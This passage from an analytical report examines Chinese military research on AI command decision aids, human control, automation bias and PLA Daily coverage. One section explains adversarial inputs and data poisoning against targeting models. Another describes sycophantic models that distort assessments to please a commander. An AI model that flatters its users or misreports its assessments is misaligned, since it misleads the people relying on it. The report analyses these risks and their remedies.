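Here p_c and p_m are the chances that the commander and the machine decide correctly, V is the value of a correct decision, c is the value lost per minute of delay, and t is the extra time the commander needs. Suppose the commander is right 90% of the time and the machine 80%, V is 100 points, and the commander needs five more minutes. The commander's better judgement is worth 10 points, so the commander decides if each minute of delay loses 1 point, for a total of 5, but the machine decides if each minute loses 3 points, for a total of 15.

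Under this rule, the commander makes the decisions in quiet periods but loses control in a crisis. Engineers could prevent this by giving grave decisions a higher value. At V = 200, the commander's judgement is worth 20 points, which justifies a five-minute delay even at 3 points a minute, or 15 points in total. But someone has to set V beforehand, and a decision that the program classifies as routine may turn out to be grave.

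### What CETC's researchers state and what their designs imply

CETC's researchers say little in public about who makes the final decision. The clearest passage is in the abstract of the digital twin paper by Chen and colleagues at the 28th Institute. It describes command and control systems as a fusion of humans and machines (人机融合), and gives this as one reason the systems are hard to model. It also lists "intelligent cognitive decision-making" among the key technologies. Chen and colleagues clearly expect people to remain part of a command system, but the abstract doesn't specify which decisions those people would make.

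The institute's airshow claim of "intelligent" assistance for commanders describes a decision aid, as does the title of Shi Xin's CETC thesis, which refers to recommending plans. Kania cites a 2024 article on large models for intelligentized operations, by Sun Xuyun and Yao Wei of the 28th Institute, as an example of growing interest in using such models to improve the OODA loop, which could still include a commander.

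The implied position is less cautious, since Yang and colleagues want models to make decisions about fleeting targets. An engineer can want software to decide what to do about a missile launcher that is about to drive away, but only to assist the commander in planning the whole operation. The CETC papers are compatible with people keeping the larger decisions and software handling many of the quick ones, but they don't specify where the boundary lies.

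### Level of command and time

PLA writers often cite recent wars to justify faster decisions. A May 2021 *PLA Daily* article estimates that the OODA loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike targets almost at once. The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience have become dull and slow.

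These figures probably compare different kinds of decision, such as planning a campaign and striking a tank with a drone within seconds of finding it. The trend is good evidence that armies now attack individual targets faster, but weak evidence that a brigade commander has only seconds to choose between a bridge and a ford. The need for speed therefore doesn't justify automation equally at every level of command.

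The next table combines the published designs with official statements. The times are rough illustrations.

| Level | Example of a decision | Time available | Likely division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weapon | Which gun fires at a mortar | Seconds to minutes | Software matches gun and target, an officer approves or supervises |
| Battalion | Where to send reconnaissance | Minutes | Software finds the gap and recommends, the commander decides |
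| Brigade | Whether to attack at the bridge or the ford | Hours | Software compares plans, the commander forms the resolve |
| Joint campaign | Where to land an invasion force | Days or weeks | Software tests plans, senior officers decide |
| National leadership | Whether to use nuclear weapons | Possibly minutes | Leaders decide, whatever the time pressure |

The last row is an exception to the pattern. Governments leave nuclear decisions to people because a mistake would be catastrophic, even though leaders under missile attack might have only minutes to decide. If time were all that mattered, there would be a strong case for leaving these decisions to software. Responsibility should therefore depend on the consequences of a decision as well as the time available. A quick tactical decision, such as whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft near a border, can also have grave consequences.

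Depending on PLA command practice, the software could give frontline commanders more independence or less. According to Kania, the PLA favors unified, centralized command at the strategic level but also wants frontline commanders to show initiative, and its theater commands seem to be training to balance the two. A battalion commander with a good planning program might depend less on instructions from above. But the same network could also let a general watch every company on a screen and correct the battalion commander's decisions. A human would still control the battle, but it would be the general, who would probably know less about the ground.

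Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA quoted by The Washington Times (2025), argues that the PLA's dual command may hinder rapid decisions with AI because political commissars have the same authority as commanders. This may be a serious disadvantage in a fast battle, but it could also make human control more effective if the commissar understands the plan well enough to question the software's recommendation.

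### The promise in the *PLA Daily*

Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, conducted the largest study of what the PLA says about commanders and AI. Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Communist Party control. Lim searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, and counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander instead of a machine. Typical wording included "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility".

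The number of such articles more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, which looks like a strong reaction to the spread of AI. But the number that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI and related subjects | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

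The share rose by only 1.4 percentage points. If it had stayed at the 2018 level, the newspaper would have published about 117 such articles in 2025, so growing coverage of AI accounts for 72 of the 108 additional articles. The affirmations grew only slightly faster than the narrower group of articles linking AI to command, which Lim found had roughly tripled.

The figures therefore show that the newspaper kept repeating the promise as its interest in AI grew, not that it became much more worried about machines taking command. One article from 2018 already calls the human the "leading factor" in war.

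The newspaper's enthusiasm for AI is just as official. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that in April 2026 the newspaper urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and described the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point. The commentary said the PLA would inevitably embrace the technology. The newspaper considers this compatible with the commander's authority because it assigns AI to process information and produce options.

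Lim acknowledges two main limits of the study. The newspaper is an official publication, and the keyword counts measure how often it uses certain wording, without a close reading of each article. A search could presumably count an article that mentions the commander's authority in one perfunctory sentence, even if the rest of it praises automation.

The newspaper defends human command mostly on professional grounds. Arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against taking this ratio at face value, because an officer who defends the commander's authority is also defending the officer corps against algorithms or political interference.

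Lim then contrasts the PLA's insistence that experienced commanders are irreplaceable with Xi's removal of such commanders. Xi appointed six other members to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and five are gone. The one who remains, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have a permanent holder. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that the official explanations for the January 2026 removals include corruption and undermining the system that concentrates military authority in the commission's chairman.

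This contrast affects the value of the promise. Although both have the same authority on paper, a commander with thirty years' experience may reject a bad recommendation at a glance, while an acting commander in a new post may accept it. The contrast doesn't prove that software will replace the missing officers, and Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for using software to replace them.

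The purges may also affect the accuracy of the software's data. Decision aids that use readiness reports, supply data or personnel records depend on officers to report honestly, while a program that identifies ships from satellite images is less vulnerable to false reporting. Suppose a frightened battalion commander reports having 90% of the required fuel but has only 60%. The planning program will recommend an attack that the battalion can't finish, and the brigade commander will have no obvious reason to object.

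Lim counted about 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, with annual totals rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article connecting false reports made under political pressure to the data that military AI depends on. Editors may be unable to print that argument, so its absence is weak evidence that officers haven't noticed the danger.

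### *China Military Science* and the official position

Two articles in the summer 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defense journal, show that the official line allows different views of the commander's role. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, writes that algorithms should create the best plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. In the other, researchers from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology recommend stronger joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and develop plans. This account comes from an August 2026 report by Dmytro Sizov on the Ukrainian site Internetua, which seems to be a translation of a Bloomberg article.

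Zhu's sentence is more striking because a serving general is proposing to automate decisions, not just the work that leads up to them. But the wording was translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, and "decision-making" could refer to anything from assigning guns to forming the resolve. "Real time" suggests that he means the faster, smaller decisions. The second article is clearly consistent with the *PLA Daily*'s position. Both articles come from PLA institutions, so neither shows what CETC is building. The journal may have printed them together because its editors saw no conflict between them.

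The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control states that military uses of AI should "ensure that human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems remain under human control. A month earlier, China told a United Nations committee that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" and comply with international humanitarian law. Yuan quotes both statements in *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) and notes that China has declined to join declarations from the international conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Some analysts think Beijing wants to keep as much freedom of action as possible. The United States also did not join the February 2026 declaration.

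The white paper's wording puts few limits on planning software. A program that ranks attack plans isn't a weapon, so the rule about weapons systems may not apply to it. The rule about responsibility does apply, but a commander who approves a plan after ten seconds is fully responsible for it despite having hardly controlled it.

The commitment on nuclear weapons is more specific. Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's account. Chinese experts seem to share this caution. Yuan finds that they have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and stress human intervention. They worry about errors that nobody can explain or predict, miscalculation when leaders have too little time, and the risk that an enemy could corrupt the data and cause unintended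 escalation.

The promise covers the final decision but not how software may shape the information behind it. If an early-warning program reports an attack with 95% confidence and leaders have eight minutes to respond, the leaders still decide, but the program's report has largely framed their decision. Little is publicly known about how far China has integrated AI into its nuclear command system, so outsiders can't judge how serious this problem is.

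### Formal and effective control

Formal control means that a person has the authority to approve, change or stop an action. Effective control also requires time to examine the action, enough information to judge it, real alternatives and the freedom to reject it. The official statements and the articles that Lim counted mainly promise formal control. Most of the designs would also preserve formal control, at least for the choice of a plan. Effective control depends on how a headquarters uses the software.

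If a program sends an officer 12 recommendations an hour, the officer has five minutes for each, but at 60 an hour the officer has only one. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes because the officer has to open two reports and look at the map. The officer can then check 15 recommendations an hour. If 60 arrive, the officer must either approve the other 45 without a proper check or not approve them.

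Even 12 an hour may be too many. The checks take 48 of every 60 minutes, which seems manageable, but recommendations don't arrive evenly in a battle. If they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the officer starts on one:

wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of time the officer is busy (0.8), and s is the time per check (four minutes). The average wait is eight minutes, so a recommendation takes 12 minutes on average to clear, by which time a moving target may be gone. If getting the commissar's agreement adds two minutes to each check, each hour brings 72 minutes of work and the queue keeps growing. The officer will be under pressure to check less carefully long before the workload reaches that level.

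A headquarters could respond by requiring the officer's approval less often. The officer might spend an hour deciding which kinds of target the program may engage, in which area and until when, and then supervise it. Although this formally reduces human control, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, it may give the officer more influence over the battle than 60 hurried approvals, provided that the limits are narrow and the officer can stop the program in time.

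James Johnson, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important throughout the chain of command, because machines can't reliably understand the strategic environment. *A Look at the Uncertainty of Intelligentized Operational Command* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article, makes the related argument that technology has embedded uncertainty in every link of the command chain, in a form that is harder to see, rather than removing it. If so, the commander has more to check, with fewer visible signs that checking is needed.

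Outside the armed forces, Chinese psychologists have studied how to divide authority between people and machines. Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo and colleagues (2025) treat the allocation of decision-making power as one of four main problems in human-machine decisions, and warn against giving machines too little power as well as too much. The warning also applies in a headquarters, where an officer who insists on approving every radio frequency may have no time to notice that all three recommended plans are frontal attacks.

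### When approval becomes a formality

A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove that officers had stopped thinking. If 98% of the recommendations are sound, an attentive officer should approve about 98% of them. A commander might also approve every recommendation because the program has learned to recommend what the commander already prefers, such as crossing a river at a ford. According to Liu, the *PLA Daily* has called it a "severe threat" that models alter facts to suit their users' biases.

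Planting deliberate errors would be a better test. Suppose the directors of an exercise hide 20 faulty recommendations in a set of 200. If the officers reject 10% of the faulty recommendations and 10% of the sound ones, their approval is no evidence that a recommendation is sound. If they reject 80% of the faulty ones and only 5% of the sound ones, they are exercising judgement. The planted errors would have to include omissions, such as a missing option, as well as obvious mistakes, such as a gun firing beyond its range.

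The directors could also show the same three plans to many officers in random order. If the officers judge the plans on their merits, a plan's position should have little effect on how often they choose it. If 80% of them choose whichever plan the program puts first, their choices depend mostly on the ranking. Alternatively, the directors could ask officers to write down their own choice before seeing the recommendation, then record how often they switch and whether switching improves the result.

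Ordinary records would also help show how much officers actually decide. If an explanation takes 40 seconds to read and officers typically approve the recommendation in eight, they aren't reading the explanation. The software's settings would show whether an unanswered recommendation lapses, so that an officer has to consent to it, or takes effect after a delay such as 30 seconds. In the second case silence counts as approval, and a busy officer approves many recommendations without knowing it.

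What happens after a failure might be the most revealing evidence. Suppose two officers each lose a company, one after following the program and the other after overriding it. If only the officer who overrode it has to explain the decision to an investigation, other officers will learn that agreeing with the program is safer. They would still have full authority to refuse its recommendations, but strong personal reasons never to do so.

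## Trust, explainability and failure

The commander's right to reject a recommendation matters most when the software is wrong. Chinese researchers have written a lot about how military AI could fail, and Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET surveys their views in detail. The study covers every kind of military AI, so only some of its findings concern planning software.

### Chinese doubts before ChatGPT

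Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and read 130 on military AI in full. The study focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or fielding the technology, including 20 by PLA affiliates and 16 by defense-industry researchers. The other 71 don't, so doubt was common in this literature but far from universal.

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology is the most common affiliation, with a count of 14. CETC's data-link laboratory, with five, and its electronics research academy, with four, are also among the top seven. These counts probably refer to authors rather than articles, because the five industry bodies on the list total 23 and industry researchers wrote only 16 articles. CETC's nine could therefore come from two or three papers. The 28th Institute isn't on the list, though Bresnick cites a 2022 article from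 its journal about AI in American and Russian nuclear forces.

Bresnick lists 20 examples of concerns about whether AI deserves trust. Eight are about explainability (可解释性), or how well a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. Some authors call it one of the main bottlenecks in AI development. Others fear that officers won't trust advice they can't understand, and some see particular danger in using opaque algorithms for nuclear command and early warning.

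The researchers warn that AI still has serious limitations in reliability, or the ability to perform a task correctly time after time, and that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely. They also doubt its robustness, or ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Some think people may never be able to control AI completely, and that losing control of it in a crisis could cause escalation.

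Some of these concerns may have originated in the US. Five of the 20 examples come at least partly from one article, by Zeng Zilin, about the US Army's adoption of AI. Both examples about control come from articles on the law of AI weapons, not from engineering papers.

Bresnick cautions that these are perceptions, which may not match reality, and that the study leaves out other obstacles, such as problems with personnel and operational concepts. The study may also exaggerate how much Chinese researchers worry about escalation compared with bad plans, because each search term paired AI or machine learning with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". A paper on planning software could easily use none of these words in its title or abstract.

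The study also records opinion from before large language models became widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the study period ended. The authors describe AI as "weak", suited to specific tasks with clear boundaries and poor at abstract concepts. That judgement is now outdated, since a language model can summarize patrol reports and discuss a plan. The doubts about the PLA's lack of combat experience still apply, as do those about explainability, because language models' recommendations are even harder to trace.

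In December 2024 Chai and Hsieh, two researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, argued in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that China could not soon catch up with the United States in military AI, partly because of American technology restrictions. They thought the PLA could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by finding new tactics for existing equipment. PLA authors have meanwhile begun writing about the faults of language models, including their tendency to flatter the user.

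### How the failures happen

An opaque recommendation is a problem mainly when it surprises the officer who receives it. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that seems certain to fail. They begin with Ulysses Grant's stalled campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant marched his army past the city and crossed the Mississippi below it, against the advice of his subordinate William Sherman, and won. A program might propose an equally strange plan because it has found a real opportunity or because it has made a mistake.

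Suppose a program makes 100 surprising recommendations, of which 40 are brilliant and 60 are wrong. (The figures in this and the following examples are invented.) An officer who can't see the reasons can accept them all and make 60 mistakes, or reject them all and miss 40 opportunities. If explanations let the officer judge three-quarters of each kind correctly, the officer accepts 30 of the brilliant recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones.

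Programs can make errors in unfamiliar situations because they extend patterns from their training to conditions where those patterns no longer hold. For example, a program might be trained on twenty exercises in which a ford was between 40 and 80 centimeters deep and every extra 10 centimeters added a minute to a company's crossing. If heavy rain raises the depth to 140 centimeters, the program adds six minutes to the longest crossing in its training data, but the company can't cross because its trucks stall in water deeper than 120 centimeters. The program could warn the staff that the depth is outside the range of its training data, but only if its engineers had recorded depth.

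An enemy can also manipulate what the program receives. Bresnick's authors worry about adversarial samples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err. The alterations can be tiny because their effects add up. If a program scores a target by multiplying each measurement by a weight wᵢ and adding the results, an enemy who can shift every measurement by a small amount ε can change the score by up to:

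ε × Σ|wᵢ|

With 1,000 measurements and weights of average size 0.5, shifting each measurement by 0.01 can change the score by 5 points. Shifting just one would typically change it by 0.005. Neural networks are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness. The attack is harder on a battlefield than in a laboratory, because the enemy has to guess the weights and can't adjust a thousand sensor readings separately.

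Corrupting the training data may be easier. A May 2020 article in the *PLA Daily* warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data are poisoned, and Chang wants Taiwan to poison the PLA's data. This can be done without hacking. For example, an army could always park fuel trucks beside its missile launchers in peacetime, knowing that Chinese satellites are watching. A program trained on the images may learn to treat the trucks as a sign of launchers, and may then miss the launchers if the army leaves the trucks behind when war starts.

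Much of the argument about scarce combat data comes from a 2022 article by Li Boxia and three co-authors in the journal of CETC's research academy, though publication there doesn't prove that they work for CETC. The PLA lacks combat records, and they point out that exercises, one substitute, don't match the scale and intensity of a real war. Even a war might not produce good training data, because confusion and deception make it hard to label what happened. If analysts label a feigned retreat as a real one, the program learns to chase the enemy into traps.

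Some of the PLA's data also exist only on paper, and few of these records reach a computer, according to authors from the Dalian Naval Academy writing about naval gunnery. This leads to inaccuracies and prevents other units from using the data to train their own systems. It could also distort the sample. If only the best-equipped units type up their records, a planning program trained on them will overestimate other units. Digitization would not correct the false reports that Lim fears frightened officers may submit.

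Testing should reveal these faults, but Bresnick's authors complain that the PLA lacks standards for it, that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that nobody can test a system in every possible scenario. The expense is easy to understand. If a program fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 299 independent tests without a failure is:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%

A unit that wants to be 95% confident of a failure rate below 1% needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure. The result holds only for the kinds of situations tested, and a major software update may require another 300 tests. Without a common standard, one institute might report a score of 95% on easy scenarios and another 85% on hard ones, and the buyer would not be able to tell which program is better.

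Over-reliance, or automation bias, is a fault in how people use software, and more accurate software can make it worse. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, so officers check every recommendation and catch 80% of the errors. The headquarters then acts on two bad recommendations in every hundred. If a newer program is right 97% of the time and the officers therefore stop checking, the headquarters acts on three. In a related argument for the US Army War College, *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) says armies should pay less attention to the reliability of the model alone and more to how well people and machines work together.

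Officers who stop checking a machine's output may also lose the ability to do so. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry that isn't specifically about China, found that relying too much on automated tools may weaken professional judgement. It also found that personnel need enough skill and experience to challenge a machine's output and to keep working when their systems degrade.

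### How errors add up

A planning system usually has several programs in a row, so a small error rate in each can become a large one overall. Suppose one program assesses the situation, another drafts a plan and a third tests the plan in simulation. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

More than a quarter of the recommendations would then contain at least one mistake. For all three programs to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 96.5% of the time. If an officer checked only the final step, the simulation, and caught every error in it, the whole chain would still be free of error only 81% of the time, because the assessment or the draft could be wrong.

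Real errors are rarely independent, since one false report might mislead all three programs at once. All three would be right 90% of the time if their errors always coincided and 70% if they never did, so the estimate of 73% is near the bottom of the possible range. But when the errors coincide, the simulation will approve the plans that the false report has ruined.

Not every mistake leads to a bad decision. The program might misjudge the enemy's intent and still recommend the ford, which could be the right choice for other reasons. However, a unit that buys three programs, each of which scored 90% on its own test, may find that they perform worse together than those scores suggest. Some of Bresnick's authors recognize this problem and want manufacturers, network suppliers and users to test each product separately before linking them. Others recommend tests to help combine the parts into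 one system.

### Software that flatters the commander

On 9 June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. According to Liu's report, the article attributes this to how engineers train models and to user feedback. It says a sycophantic model can trap a commander in an "information cocoon", distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives to support a choice the commander has already made. This could lead to miscalculation, unnecessary losses and collateral damage.

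Training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it. Engineers often show people two answers and ask which is better, then train the model to give answers that people prefer. A standard formula for the preference is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the values that people place on the two answers. Suppose they give an answer 1 point for being accurate and 1.2 points for agreeing with their own opinion. When accuracy and agreement conflict, an honest correction gets 1 point and a flattering error gets 1.2, so people choose the flattering error 55% of the time. Although this preference is slight, a model that learns to produce the highest-rated answer may flatter nearly every time.

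An AI assistant that always agrees with a commander can create false confidence. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy will stay at the bridge. If an assistant that judges independently and is right 80% of the time agrees, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 86%. If the assistant would have agreed anyway, the probability should stay at 60%. A commander who can't tell which kind of assistant is in use will be 86% confident in both cases and may keep too few troops in reserve.

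Subordinates have always flattered commanders, but a commander can ask several officers, at least one of whom may disagree. A headquarters with a single model faces the same tendency to flatter with every answer. If the commander favors crossing a river at the ford and the chief of staff favors the bridge, the model's answers may support each one's choice when they consult it separately.

Keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent this error, because the human's opinion causes it. A better safeguard would be to ask the model for its assessment before the commander states a preference. Engineers could also test the model by giving it the same reports twice, once with a commander who prefers the ford and once with one who prefers the bridge. If the recommendation changes, the commander's preference is influencing it.

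### Uncertainty that doesn't appear on the screen

The *PLA Daily*'s 5 November 2026 article on hidden uncertainty in the command chain accepts that AI has widened what a headquarters can detect, sped up its calculations and made the battlefield much more transparent.

Such a clear picture can hide uncertainty. Once a program has merged the drone's report with the radio intercept near the bridge, the map shows a single symbol. When the commander later sees a recommended plan, the screen may not show that the plan depends on a doubtful match.

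Two other *PLA Daily* contributors, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, had made a similar argument in June about "precise command", the idea that better data allow a commander to direct forces in fine detail. They support the idea but warn that pursuing precision mechanically can lead to misjudgement and rigid tactics, and that too much information may create new kinds of uncertainty. They advise commanders to practice making decisions with incomplete information and to avoid stifling subordinates' initiative.

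The newspaper has published differing views on this. In July it ran a call for a leap in intelligent command and control. On 24 November, less than three weeks after the article on uncertainty, it printed a much more hopeful one by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng. They expect algorithms to rate how reliable and timely each report is, discard the noise and give the commander only what is useful. People would judge the nature of a situation and machines would measure it. They also want commanders to stop seeking certainty and use probabilities to choose a satisfactory plan.

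Showing probabilities would partly address the concern about hidden uncertainty if the figures were accurate, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance actually happen. Engineers need many past cases to check this, and the PLA has few from real combat. The filter is riskier because if 39 reports describe a ford as clear and one patrol reports mines there, the software could easily discard the patrol's report as noise.

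Zhang and Meng also write that understanding in war will expand from what people can comprehend to what machines can calculate, including connections that people would hardly notice. Such connections would be useful if they are real, but relying on them conflicts with the demand for explainability, since an officer can't easily check a connection that only the machine can find.

### The proposed remedies

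Bresnick's authors suggest many remedies for these failures, but Bresnick reports no tests of any of them. The table adds evidence from elsewhere.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable models | Opaque recommendations | No reported test with PLA officers |
| Knowledge graphs | Scarce data, some unfamiliar situations | No reported test in command |
| Small-sample learning | Scarce combat data | Successes on civilian tasks, no reported test in command |
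| Simulation | Scarce data, unfamiliar situations | Tests inside simulators, none against a real war |
| Human checks | Errors that an officer can recognize | Some support from a simulated carrier deck |
| Test standards | Weak or incomparable tests | No reported comparison of results before and after |

An explanation is useful only if it identifies what caused the recommendation. Staff can test this by removing an input and running the program again. If deleting one drone report makes the program recommend crossing at the bridge instead of the ford, the recommendation depends on that report, and the staff can send a patrol to confirm it. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence, because the model can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

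Knowledge graphs let engineers supply facts that the training data lack. A graph recording that trucks can't drive through more than 120 centimeters of water would have prevented the mistake at the flooded ford. It wouldn't help with something the engineers didn't know about, such as a new enemy tactic.

Small-sample methods are designed to learn more from each example. Transfer learning starts with a related problem with plenty of data, such as civilian trucks in floods, and adapts the result to military vehicles. Bayesian program learning builds a small model of how an example could have been produced, and became known for learning handwritten characters from a single example. But those characters weren't written to deceive, so this success is little evidence that the method could infer an enemy's intent.

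Li Boxia and colleagues favor parallel systems, in which algorithms train in unfamiliar simulated environments. Engineers can simulate any flood or ambush they can imagine, but the simulator may still differ from war in ways nobody has noticed. Other researchers would pay commercial firms to process military data, which could help with the paper records.

Some authors recommend blockchain, a shared record that is very difficult to alter secretly, to defend against cyberattacks. It could show that nobody had changed a report after a patrol submitted it, but it would not detect a report that was false from the start, such as when a decoy fools the patrol or an officer invents a fuel figure.

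Human checks have the best evidence behind them, though it isn't strong. It comes from the simulated carrier deck, where commanders improved the machine's routes by correcting them. An officer who has just heard a model's favorable assessment of an attack plan is much less able to correct it than those commanders were to correct the routes.

Nothing else about these systems can be judged without test standards. The 2025 Chinese standard for wargame systems is a modest start, but it covers their design, and a well-designed system can still give bad advice. Testing systems on a standard set of difficult scenarios that their developers had never seen would be much more informative.

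### Is unreliable AI wrong or merely useless?

According to CSET's summary, the Chinese writers Bresnick studied fear that unreliable AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians and attack friendly forces, and that it would be less effective in battle. These concerns overlap, since attacks on friendly forces also weaken the side using the system. Soldiers who distrust a system may refuse to use it, however well it works.

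If engineers made the software extremely reliable, objections about accidents, poor data and misleading inputs would lose most of their force. These are most of the objections Bresnick found. But researchers who say that AI can't make value judgements might still consider it wrong for a machine to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a bridge, even if it predicted the deaths correctly.

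The articles seem to divide similarly by subject. Papers on the law of weapons discuss whether humans can keep control, while papers on equipment report problems with data and tests. Engineers may care about ethics but think a technical journal is the wrong place to discuss it, so their silence is weak evidence of indifference. But the published arguments for caution are mostly practical, and they would weaken as the software improved.

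In a 2020 article that Bresnick cites, the civilian academics Jia Zifang and Wang Dong describe the AI of the time as a tool for processing data according to explicit rules. They argue that it speeds up the decision loop and strengthens conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. Most of the writers Bresnick cites were more worried about strategic stability, but they still seemed to favor developing the weapons.

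The *PLA Daily*'s 2020 article explains why people might field AI they consider unsafe. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power would be safer if all of them waited, but none dares to fall behind. The article also warns that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics to strategy, and that shorter decision times would make it more tempting to strike first. Another *PLA Daily* article, published a year later, describes windows of advantage in battle as fleeting. An officer who accepts both arguments may know that a recommendation needs checking and still believe there is no time to check it.

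## How foreign analysts read the research

Foreign analysts disagree about why the PLA wants command software that its own writers partly distrust. Some think China's leaders want to centralize command and compensate for officers they don't trust. Others think the software is meant to assist those officers. Kania sees it mainly as equipment for a contest between rival command systems. Several analysts doubt that the PLA can build much of it soon.

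### Software for officers the leadership distrusts

Bresnick and his CSET co-authors make the case about distrust most forcefully in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They write that China's leaders fear the PLA's chain of command could not keep up in a fast-changing war. The US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained personnel who use AI, but the PLA "may be tempted" to treat decision aids as alternatives to weak, inexperienced officers. Bresnick and his co-authors worry that a headquarters relying too much on computer analysis could misinterpret a military or diplomatic signal.

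Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies is more cautious. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), she writes that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command, which the chapter's subtitle calls a "battle brain", as the next step after unmanned weapons, though a distant one. Better simulations would train troops who have never fought and produce data for the AI. Nouwens adds that if corruption persists in the PLA's high ranks, the leadership could turn to AI command to overcome disloyalty. Her forecast is conditional and doesn't establish that Chinese leaders want such a system now.

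The best support for this reading comes from outside the AI literature. Xi has complained about commanders' judgement since 2015 and has removed most of the senior officers he appointed in 2022. A leader with these doubts has an obvious reason to buy software that advises officers, checks them or does some of their work.

But incompetence and disloyalty require different software. If the brigade commander at the bridge would never have thought of crossing at the ford, a program that suggests it solves the problem. The suggestion is useless if the commander refuses to attack out of opposition to the war. The software would then have to report the refusal to a higher headquarters or send orders directly to the companies. Most published Chinese designs for decision aids advise the commander on the spot, and the battalion agent even adapts to that commander's habits. Such aids could help a weak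 commander but would do little about disloyalty.

Research on the political reliability of the software itself also seems scarce. For the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with official statements and news reports. They found nothing specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI. Leaders who wanted software to take over from officers of doubtful loyalty would presumably care about this, although the RAND team suggests that the PLA may assume its AI is politically reliable. The team treats the use of AI to correct officers' shortcomings as a possibility to watch for, and doesn't claim that it is already happening.

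Sceptics can also object that an army with excellent officers would want decision aids too. The United States, Israel and Ukraine all have them. Bresnick himself, in an undated article for CEPA, a Washington research institute, suggested that the PLA's centralized decision-making might make such tools harder to use. These points don't refute the argument, since leaders who distrust their officers might buy decision aids and then deny the officers the freedom to act on them.

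### What the PLA asked vendors for

Bresnick's argument draws on the PLA's purchase requests. Probasco and colleagues at CSET assembled more than 9,000 AI-related documents that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The set includes open tenders, requests for quotations, procurement announcements and notices of planned purchases.

The researchers found these documents in a larger collection using a list of keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model used to classify whether each document was related to AI. Their broad definition excluded medical systems but included data collection and any hardware that might run AI, so the total of 9,000 is not a count of requests for AI programs, let alone command software.

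The model also translated the documents. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals, and selected requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They largely left robots, autonomous vehicles, chips, satellites, education and training for later studies, so wargames for training officers may be missing.

The table lists some of the requests for decision support. The levels of command are approximate.

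| What the PLA requested | Level |
|---|---|
| A display of major international and domestic events, with maps | National or strategic |
| Predictions of how certain kinds of events will develop | National or strategic |
| Help with "programmatic planning" in response to major events | Operational commander |
| A "collaborative tactical cloud" linking fire support and reconnaissance | Tactical |
| Automatic matching of intelligence reports by target location | Tactical |
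| Control of more than 80 airborne assets at once, over more than 200 miles | Tactical or operational |

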